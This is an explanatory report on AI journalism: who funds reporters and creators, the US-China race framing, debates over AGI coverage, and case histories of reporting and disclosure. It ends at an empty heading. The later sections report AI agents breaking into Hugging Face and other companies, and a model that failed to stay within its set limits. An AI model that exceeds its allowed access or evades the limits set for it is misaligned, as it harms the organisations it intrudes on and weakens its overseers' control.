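- In 2017, The New Yorker reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.
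- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI plan, and invoked it in support of every proposal.

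Companies cited competition with China to argue for military contracts, data centers, looser copyright rules and fewer safety laws. Using one rival to justify all of these gives reporters reason to be suspicious, though it doesn't show that the companies were wrong about China. Anthropic and researchers worried about catastrophic risk also promoted the idea of a race, arguing that the United States had to reach AGI first and should restrict China's access to advanced chips. Transformer reports that its own main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded some of that work at the research institutes RAND and CSET. Transformer's publication of an article criticizing its main funder is some evidence of its editorial independence.

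By 2026 campaigners were paying to spread the message directly. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, reprints parts of a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. Marketing agencies were offering online creators, for example, $5,000 per TikTok video to promote the message of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of a pro-industry super PAC. Lorenz found out when one of the agencies invited her to take part. In one sample script, the speaker worried that China would get personal data "from me and my kids". Two creators who posted videos about keeping AI development in America labeled them as advertisements but didn't disclose who had paid.

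#### Whether there is a real race

Reporters can reply that the race exists and that leaving it out would mislead readers. American companies do compete, and Amodei estimates that only a few months separate them. In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and because the government acts on that belief, it is news even if it is mistaken.

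Transformer mainly disputes the claim that China's government is racing toward AGI. Its article points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of the national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The article's spending comparison is weaker because it sets the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a young company, against Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, leaving out Chinese giants such as Alibaba.

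The word "race" therefore combines three claims with very different support. A reporter can check whether Chinese and American models get similar scores. Specialists in Chinese policy disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI. The claim that whoever builds AGI first will have a lasting advantage is a guess about a technology that doesn't yet exist. A story about a new Chinese model may be accurate about the scores and still leave readers believing all three claims.

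Repeatedly describing AI development as a race between the US and China may also make it more like one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it is plausible because each government can use the other's talk of a race to justify its own haste.

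### Whether to take human-level AI seriously

The race sounds much more important if it leads to human-level AI. Journalists disagree about whether to treat that outcome as a real possibility or as advertising.

*The media reckons with AGI*, an essay by Shakeel Hashim, compares news coverage of AI with that of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human-caused warming was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim says reporters then spent decades giving both sides equal weight, so the public and politicians took the problem less seriously than they should have. He fears that journalists who dismiss AGI as a marketing stunt are repeating the mistake. He argues that people inside the companies sincerely expect to build it, and independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think they could succeed within a decade or two.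 Hashim edits Transformer. When he wrote the essay at the end of 2024, he was also grants director at Tarbell, which funds this kind of reporting, so he was partly arguing for his employer's work.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because climate reporters went wrong by treating a scientific consensus as an open question, and there is no comparable consensus about AI. The Washington Post article reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. A reporter who presented imminent superintelligence as settled science would be making the opposite mistake. Hashim grants that people have wrongly predicted AGI before. His argument is stronger as a point about timing. If reporters ignore an early warning that turns out to be right, readers learn of it too late to have a say in decisions that companies have already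 made.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means* (2025), the technology critic Max Read argues against several prominent columnists, including Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who had told readers that AGI might be close. Klein wrote that people from AI laboratories and government kept coming to him to say so. Read objects that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition, and that talk of a threshold makes people imagine Frankenstein throwing a switch.

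Read also thinks the phrase is worth money. A company about to transform the economy can raise more money, and at the time OpenAI could end its partnership with Microsoft if its board declared that it had achieved AGI. In his view, a journalist who writes that AGI is coming does Altman a big favor. Read doesn't deny that the technology is powerful. He would compare it to the printing press and cover what bosses and politicians are already doing with it.

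Read is right that a financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. The commercial explanation also fits some believers poorly. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI and criticizes its safety practices, so he has little reason to help the company raise money. Weiss-Blatt suspects a different motive, tracing many warnings about AI to effective altruism and the rationality movement, which grew around the forum LessWrong. She complains that reporters seldom mention the billionaires who fund both movements. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work, which are good questions to ask optimists too.

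Hashim reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years, and those two years are nearly over. The forecast is hard to score, for the reason Read gives. But AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and a newsroom that had dismissed the whole subject as marketing would have been badly prepared for July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most useful stories probably avoid the term AGI where they can and report which tasks a system can do, how often it fails and who measured it, so that readers can judge a forecast for themselves.

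### Grants from philanthropists

Reporting of that kind takes time, and newsrooms have less and less money to pay for it. The Tarbell Center is the largest specialist funder discussed here. Its *Fellowship* describes a three-month course followed by nine months as a newsroom reporter, at a salary of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and Time.

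Tarbell also pays for individual stories and whole projects. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for work in six areas, including holding frontier AI companies to account. In October 2026 the center announced a program to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Kevin Roose is one of the podcast's two hosts.

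The funding platform Manifund keeps a database of AI safety grants, which lists about $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $23.1 million, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave $2.1 million. Together, they gave 97 percent of the total. Tarbell pays people to report on OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

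OpenAI complained about a much smaller Tarbell donor, the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks. In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. The institute was one of the nonprofits in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that Tarbell was paying the reporter. NBC quietly added a disclosure. Manifund lists $150,000 from the institute, well under 1 percent of what Tarbell has received to date.

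Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that fellows and their host newsrooms have total autonomy and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said fellows answer to those outlets' own editors. Semafor briefly hosted a fellow but ended the agreement before publishing any of their work. Tani praised the fellows' scoops but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

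The firewall covers what happens after a fellow arrives, but not the choice of fellows or which subjects get money. A funder can affect the news by deciding which reporters have jobs, even if it never changes their stories. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI, and that ideology plays no part. Yet its appeal to donors lists journalists' skepticism about transformative AI among the problems with current coverage.

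Other philanthropic funders have different priorities. The Pulitzer Center, for example, offers journalists up to $25,000 to investigate AI in areas such as policing, hiring and welfare, according to Otoibhi in *Pulitzer Center opens applications for AI Accountability Fellowships*.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gives to journalism as well, mostly to local news. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports that the company promised $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms. A 2023 deal had provided $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. OpenAI also pays for AI projects at large city newspapers through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism.

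Axios discloses in its article that it receives money from OpenAI. The money supports 13 of its local newsletters for three years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal*. One of the newsletters relies on a single reporter to cover two counties. He used ChatGPT to draft a public records request about AI in policing, noticed that three files were missing from the reply, and got them the same day after sending a follow-up letter. That seems to be a real benefit, and the subject was not flattering to the AI industry.

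OpenAI (2026) said it would provide more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to graduate students and faculty at two leading American journalism schools, Newmark at the City University of New York and Medill at Northwestern. Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's content partnerships, told Axios that the company's local news deals serve its mission and aren't a commercial necessity. OpenAI's journalism programs may well serve both its mission and its business, since reporters who learn their trade with ChatGPT are likely to keep using it.

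In a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles, typically in return for money or technology. Read said that OpenAI had apparently been offering $1 million to $5 million for an archive. When he wrote for New York magazine, he asked its owner, Vox Media, to leave his article out of its OpenAI license. Vox's lawyers told him he could not opt out or find out how OpenAI would use his work. He signed because he needed the money. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026 that if the price seems fair, "you say yes".

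Other publishers, including The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, are suing OpenAI over copyright. A lawsuit is a financial interest too, because the newspaper stands to win damages from OpenAI, while an ordinary reporter covering the story does not.

Some publishers have ties to both camps. Vox Media licenses articles to OpenAI, while its website The Verge employs Tarbell fellows. The Seattle Times is listed as a Tarbell partner newsroom and takes part in the Lenfest program. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which is also in the Lenfest program, reprinted the Washington Post's article about AI safety campaigners. It kept the line disclosing the Post's partnership with OpenAI but didn't disclose its own tie. A reader would have to look up several organizations to learn who had an interest in a single story.

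### Paid online creators

The Post's article was about money for people who mostly work outside newsrooms. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of superintelligence. Its own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science series, and that episode got 1.8 million.

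The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which organized the Berkeley event, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include anything from workplace automation to human extinction.

AI companies can outspend these groups. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report of deals worth up to $600,000 for creators who promote AI products. A deal of that size would cover the Future of Life Institute's media budget for six months. Most viewers know what a product advertisement is for, but a paid opinion about China or human extinction is harder to recognize, especially when the label doesn't name the sponsor.

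### Whether the money changed any story

The evidence is clearest for paid creators, because some of their contracts set the content. Build American AI supplied sample lines, and the Frame Fellowship set a quota. The money paid for videos that would probably not exist otherwise, but it gave funders less control over what the creators believed. After taking ControlAI's sponsorship, Green told the Post that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

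The most systematic attempt to find an effect of funding on newsrooms is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The conservative outlet reviewed stories by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Many of the stories it lists were about self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias and energy use, and the content studies found that such harms dominate AI coverage in general. The Examiner also found that some fellows wrote favorable stories.

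It makes a better point about staffing. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after the arrival of its Tarbell fellow, whose salary NBC didn't pay. The program grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Outside funding for that many salaries must change how much AI reporting gets done, even if every fellow writes exactly what a staff reporter would have.

*Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, makes the more serious accusation that Tarbell's fellows ran a coordinated campaign against Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. It bases this on four fellows publishing articles about the affair in four outlets on November 10, 2026, the day after Hashim called for Huang to resign. Two of the four quoted the same expert, whose foundation shares funders with Tarbell. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board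 reinstated him 11 days later, according to Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs*.

This is weak evidence. The newsletter concedes that The New York Times broke the story on October 29 without any Tarbell reporters. By its own count, Tarbell had 24 fellows at work, all hired to cover AI, so several of them would be expected to write about the industry's biggest scandal that week. The newsletter's case rests on timing and shared funders. It would be much stronger with an instruction from Tarbell, or an editor's account of one.

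Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's fellows read the papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. But he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

The *Machine Gods* grant suggests that philanthropic money may usually work by spreading views journalists already hold. Roose was telling readers to take AGI seriously in early 2025, more than a year before Tarbell announced the grant, so the grant cannot explain why he held that view, though it may help more people hear it. Funders who find journalists they already agree with have little need to interfere with their copy.

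No one in these disputes has identified a story that OpenAI's money softened, either. Any such effect would be hard to see because it would mostly consist of stories that editors never assigned. Local outlets are a natural place to look, since they cover the fights over new data centers.

A researcher could test for it by comparing outlets before and after they signed deals with OpenAI, using similar outlets without deals as a control:

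estimated effect = (change in critical coverage at outlets with deals) − (change at outlets without)

The subtraction removes the effects of events that changed AI coverage everywhere, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It wouldn't fully remove selection bias, because publishers that sign deals may already have been growing friendlier to AI before they signed. The same method would work for newsrooms that take Tarbell fellows, as long as the people coding the articles didn't know who had paid for each one.

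## Case histories of reporting and disclosure

Journalists and their funders often say that AI reporting has an impact, and they can usually cite a few stories as evidence. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a new employee of the Tarbell Center writing in a personal capacity, cites several, including the first two cases below. Lists like this contain only successes, and nobody seems to keep a list of good stories that changed nothing. Case histories can therefore show that reporting sometimes changes a decision, but not how often.

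### How to judge whether a report changed a decision

The first step in judging whether a report caused a decision is to establish the order of events, since a report can't have caused a decision that someone had already made. The publication date is only a rough guide, because reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, and a company may start fixing a problem as soon as a reporter contacts it.

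The next step is to look at the decision-maker's stated reason, which deserves some weight, particularly if it is embarrassing. But "we were already working on it" is easy to say, and internal messages and dated documents can sometimes show whether it was true.

Other pressures at the time are usually the hardest part to judge. Staff may be angry, a regulator may be asking questions, or the company may have had its own scare. If those pressures would have led to the same decision in the same month, the report made little difference.

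It also helps to specify which decision changed, because a company that rewrites a contract or confirms an incident hasn't necessarily changed how fast it builds AI.

### Vox and OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

In the clearest case, Vox published two articles within one week in May 2024 about the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff. The sums involved were large because OpenAI paid people partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests in stages, and employees normally treat vested equity as theirs for good. But OpenAI was a private company, so employees could usually sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer.

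Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke its terms, could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo publicly confirmed that by leaving without signing he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

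The week went as follows:

- Monday, May 13: OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. In the following days Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.
- Friday, May 17: Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Vox published Piper's first article. OpenAI then told her that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."
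- Saturday, May 18: Sam Altman apologized on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity and wrote that he hadn't known about it but should have. The team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, he added, and any former employee who was worried could contact him.
- Wednesday, May 22: Vox published a second article, with the documents. Altman and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By that evening, OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause and release most of the people it already bound.
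- Thursday, May 23: OpenAI wrote to former employees to tell them so.

The second article made Altman's apology harder to accept. Vox had obtained a termination letter, signed by Kwon, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Lightcap had signed the secrecy agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it or block its sale. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this to suggest that Altman did know, though his signature doesn't prove that he read every clause. Vox was more careful and wrote that the documents complicated the executives' account.

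According to the correspondence, OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign its exit papers. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. One man still refused to sign and got legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and instead said it would shut him out of future tender offers. Altman's statement that the company had never clawed back equity could therefore be literally true, even though OpenAI had told a former employee he wouldn't be able to sell his.

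#### What OpenAI gave up, and why

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. CNBC, which saw the message to former staff, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce any non-solicitation terms they had signed. Vox asked OpenAI to commit that no one would lose access to tender offers for refusing to sign or for criticizing the company, but OpenAI said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

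The provision had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week of the first article, which suggests that Vox's reporting prompted the change.

In a leaked message to OpenAI staff, Kwon wrote that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, which matches Altman's account. If that is true, OpenAI might have quietly changed the form for future leavers even without the reporting. But on Saturday Altman offered help only to former employees who came forward, and by Wednesday the company was promising to contact former employees and release them. Reporting is more likely to have caused this wider offer than the change to the form, since a company that was only correcting its paperwork would probably have had little reason to write to people who had left years before.

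OpenAI was under other pressure that week. It had lost its two most prominent safety researchers, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. Staff were also unhappy about the agreements, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that they raised their concerns after Vox published its story. Much of the staff pressure therefore resulted from the story and isn't a rival explanation for the change. The story seems to have worked mainly by informing a few hundred people whom OpenAI needed to keep. Broad public opinion may have mattered much less.

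The change had little practical effect at first. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found that it came with few specific allegations. The letter offered one explanation, that other agreements still kept the signatories from saying more. Even so, the change protected later critics. Under the old terms, a researcher who signed them when leaving OpenAI and then publicly called the company irresponsible would have risked losing a fortune.

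### Ian Hogarth's essay and the British taskforce

The second case is more famous but much weaker. On April 13, 2023, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British investor with stakes in more than 50 AI start-ups. Hogarth (2023) warned that the race between AI companies could destroy humanity. He urged the companies to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight. Two months later, he was running the British government's AI taskforce.

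*The Case for Journalism on AI* says the essay reportedly played an important role in creating the political will to set up that taskforce. The dates don't support this, because ministers had announced the taskforce in March 2023, before the essay appeared, according to the UK government's April 24 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The £100 million came eleven days after the essay, but officials had probably planned it already, since that is very little time to find such a sum.

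The essay could still have changed what the taskforce did. In April the government wanted it to build "sovereign" British capability and spread AI through public services, and safety was one aim among several. By June 18, when the government named Hogarth chair, safety research had become a key focus for the coming months. On September 7 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, according to a ministerial statement published by Parliament. It later became Britain's AI Safety Institute, whose staff test unreleased models.

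But ministers were hearing the same message from many people that spring, so Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, would have had plenty of reasons to worry about AI even if he had never read the Financial Times. The open letter calling for a six-month pause came out in March. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Sunak at Downing Street in May. At the end of that month, the same three executives signed the statement on extinction.

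The UK government said it chose Hogarth for his expertise, commercial experience and connections across the industry. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, doesn't mention his essay. Still, the essay was widely read and quite likely helped bring him to ministers' attention. If so, its main effect was to get him the job of chair, in which he had far more influence than he'd had as a columnist.

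Hogarth said in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) that the taskforce would give priority to nearer-term risks such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which readers of his essay on superintelligence might not have expected. He worked unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies building large models. Most people who write to a newspaper about AI have no such holdings and no prospect of advising a prime minister, so his case has limited value as a model for how non-specialists can influence policy.

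### Two stories with less to show for them

In October 2025, NBC reported on OpenAI's legal threats to its nonprofit critics. During a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI had served subpoenas (legal demands for documents and messages) on several of these groups. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. They saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them.

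On October 10, before NBC's report, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, posted an account of a sheriff's deputy bringing a subpoena to his home during dinner. At least one senior OpenAI employee had also publicly expressed discomfort about it before NBC reported. NBC showed that several organizations had the same complaint, which made it harder to dismiss as an isolated case.

There is little evidence that NBC's story about OpenAI's subpoenas changed much. California's governor had signed the AI safety law that Encode supported before the story ran, so the story can't have influenced that decision. OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which several of the groups opposed, went ahead at the end of October. OpenAI defended the subpoenas, and there is no good evidence that it withdrew any of them because of the story. The best-documented change was that NBC added a disclosure about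 who funded its reporter. The story may have made companies more reluctant to send similar subpoenas, but this is hard to check because there is no record of subpoenas that were never sent.

In September 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that one of Google's Gemini models had entered three companies, Google confirmed it. The report came too late to prevent the incident, but it probably influenced when the public found out and whether Google had to answer questions about it.

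Google might have planned to publish its own account later. A dated draft, or evidence of when Google told the three companies, would show whether it had. Without either, the fairest reading is that the Journal's report brought the disclosure sooner than Google would have, if Google would have made one at all. No evidence connects the report to a decision about training or releasing Gemini.

Anthropic had disclosed something similar without a newspaper exposing it first. On July 30 it announced that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of those tests dated back to April. Voluntary disclosure therefore isn't always quick, although a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

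### Disclosures that did not begin with the press

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company didn't work out until July 20, four days after that disclosure, that the intruders had probably been its own agents. It then moved to contain them.

This sequence passes the test more easily than most newspaper stories. OpenAI acted after the notice and because of what the notice told it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) tied the changes to the break-in. The break-in was obviously a major pressure, and the notice can't be separated from it. But if Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

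On August 26 OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published theirs. OpenAI had limited what METR could examine, but the outside reports still gave journalists better evidence than the company's word. A columnist for Der Spiegel wrote in September that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed such warnings as public relations through fear. He changed his mind because of the hacking and the independent reports on it. *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, a press review by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, includes his column.

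A UK parliamentary committee also responded to the incident, asking ministers in a published letter what they had concluded from it, what reporting rules applied to such events and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. If a committee has to ask which reporting rules exist, a government can't count on hearing about the next incident promptly.

Australia received late notice of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, and a hearing followed in October 2026. Late notice matters even if an intrusion does no lasting damage, because until somebody tells a government, it can't warn the people affected or ask for records while they are fresh. A hearing can establish who knew and when, but only a legal duty to report by a deadline would reliably get a government the information sooner.

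Sometimes the press discloses a decision that outsiders had no part in. On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had made the decision before the article appeared, reportedly because of its own test results, though readers could easily have thought that media pressure had stopped a dangerous model. The Journal deserves credit for informing the public of the decision.

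### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a far larger audience than any of these stories. Coxon, 27, was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked on pretraining. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." His most widely shared claim, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, was that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

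The thread was testimony about what people inside the companies believed and were willing to say in private. Unlike Hugging Face's notice, it revealed no new incident. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they thought that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

Testimony like this is usually hard to check, but a senior colleague confirmed part of it almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He thought the risk from current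 models was low.

Hubinger's reply may be the most informative part of the episode. A resigning employee might be exaggerating or acting on a grudge, but someone who still works at the company has much less reason to make it look reckless. The reply doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree with him, since neither man had surveyed anyone.

#### What the coverage added and left out

Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press article from September 10, reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later put the figure at more than 125 million views. One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller than 100 million, though still very large for a thread about pretraining.

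Interviews followed on CNN and in The Wall Street Journal, WIRED and Axios, with qualifications that the headlines mostly lacked. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current models posed no risk of extinction, though at worst they could do a lot of damage by hacking into infrastructure. He feared a later system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it. His charge in Axios was milder than the one in his first post. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but worried about what would happen as the pressure increased.

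His warning was more urgent in other interviews. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. WIRED reported that his former colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity. People who saw only CNN could have come away expecting the danger much later than people who read only the Journal.

Some of the coverage misstated how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Fortune's headline referred to what he had seen in three years there, and NDTV also reported a three-year stint. Coxon made clear in his own post that the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. The mistake made him seem a much more experienced witness to Anthropic than he was, since most of what he knew firsthand must have come from OpenAI.

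His short stay also weakens the suspicion that he was advertising his employer. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any stock vests, so he left with none and would have gained nothing from a rise in the company's valuation. He may have had other motives, such as wanting attention.

Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, and he urged researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions. An X user quoted in The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* nevertheless complained that he had offered no solutions. The ban was his most concrete proposal, but it spread much less widely than his prediction.

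#### Amodei's essay and the political response

On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

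Coxon's post probably gave Amodei's essay a much larger and more worried readership. It may also have prompted the essay, since the order of events allows it, but Amodei had reason to write one whether or not an employee had quit. Anthropic's models had already broken into other organizations, and Mint points out that the company had recently announced measures to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. A draft of the essay from before September 8 would largely rule out Coxon as the cause.

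OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, the day after Coxon's post, but a large company rarely writes a policy on federal law overnight, so the post may not have prompted the call. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI the same week. The title of Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that the investigation concerned the July break-in, so Coxon's warning was at most a secondary cause.

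The White House at first rejected the idea of restraint. Axios reported that by September 14 President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Signing was voluntary and no court could enforce the accord, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

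The tone changed markedly in two weeks, during a period of heavy coverage. Everyone who signed also gave up fairly little, since the companies' leaders had already asked for some form of oversight and OpenAI had just paused training after another incident. Public alarm, industry lobbying and the incidents all favored some kind of action, so nobody can say how much the news coverage contributed to the accord.

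#### The critics

Kommersant's mid-September press review suggests that few commentators denied there was a problem. The disagreements it records are mostly about motive. The review covers five publications, which the newspaper's editors chose, so it is only a sample of opinion.

A writer in The Times of London thought that H. G. Wells, who wrote *The War of the Worlds*, would have been skeptical of apocalyptic warnings from multimillionaires such as Musk and Altman, but accepted that scientists understand less and less about how their systems work. The Indian Express objected that there is no empirical way to calculate the probability of extinction, and that the people giving estimates have a commercial interest in the rules. It argued that readers could doubt Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and still want to protect people's right to make important decisions.

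Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the American proposals as a plan to hold back China with technological barriers and called it a quiet cold war. American readers took Amodei's essay as a call for caution, but some Chinese readers took it as a threat. This is awkward for Amodei, whose third step depends on cooperation between governments.

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a related argument earlier. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. The accusation is plausible enough to check, since large companies can often afford to follow rules that small ones can't. But it fits Amodei better than Coxon, because Coxon gave up his stock and asked for a ban that would have stopped Anthropic's work too.

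Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, objects for a different reason. He doubts how capable the systems are. Just before Coxon resigned, Marcus was disputing that OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. Even if he is right, the July break-in is no less serious, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to match human intelligence in every respect. His objection does count against Coxon's timetable, which depends on AI systems soon being able to improve themselves with little human help.

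#### Consequences up to December

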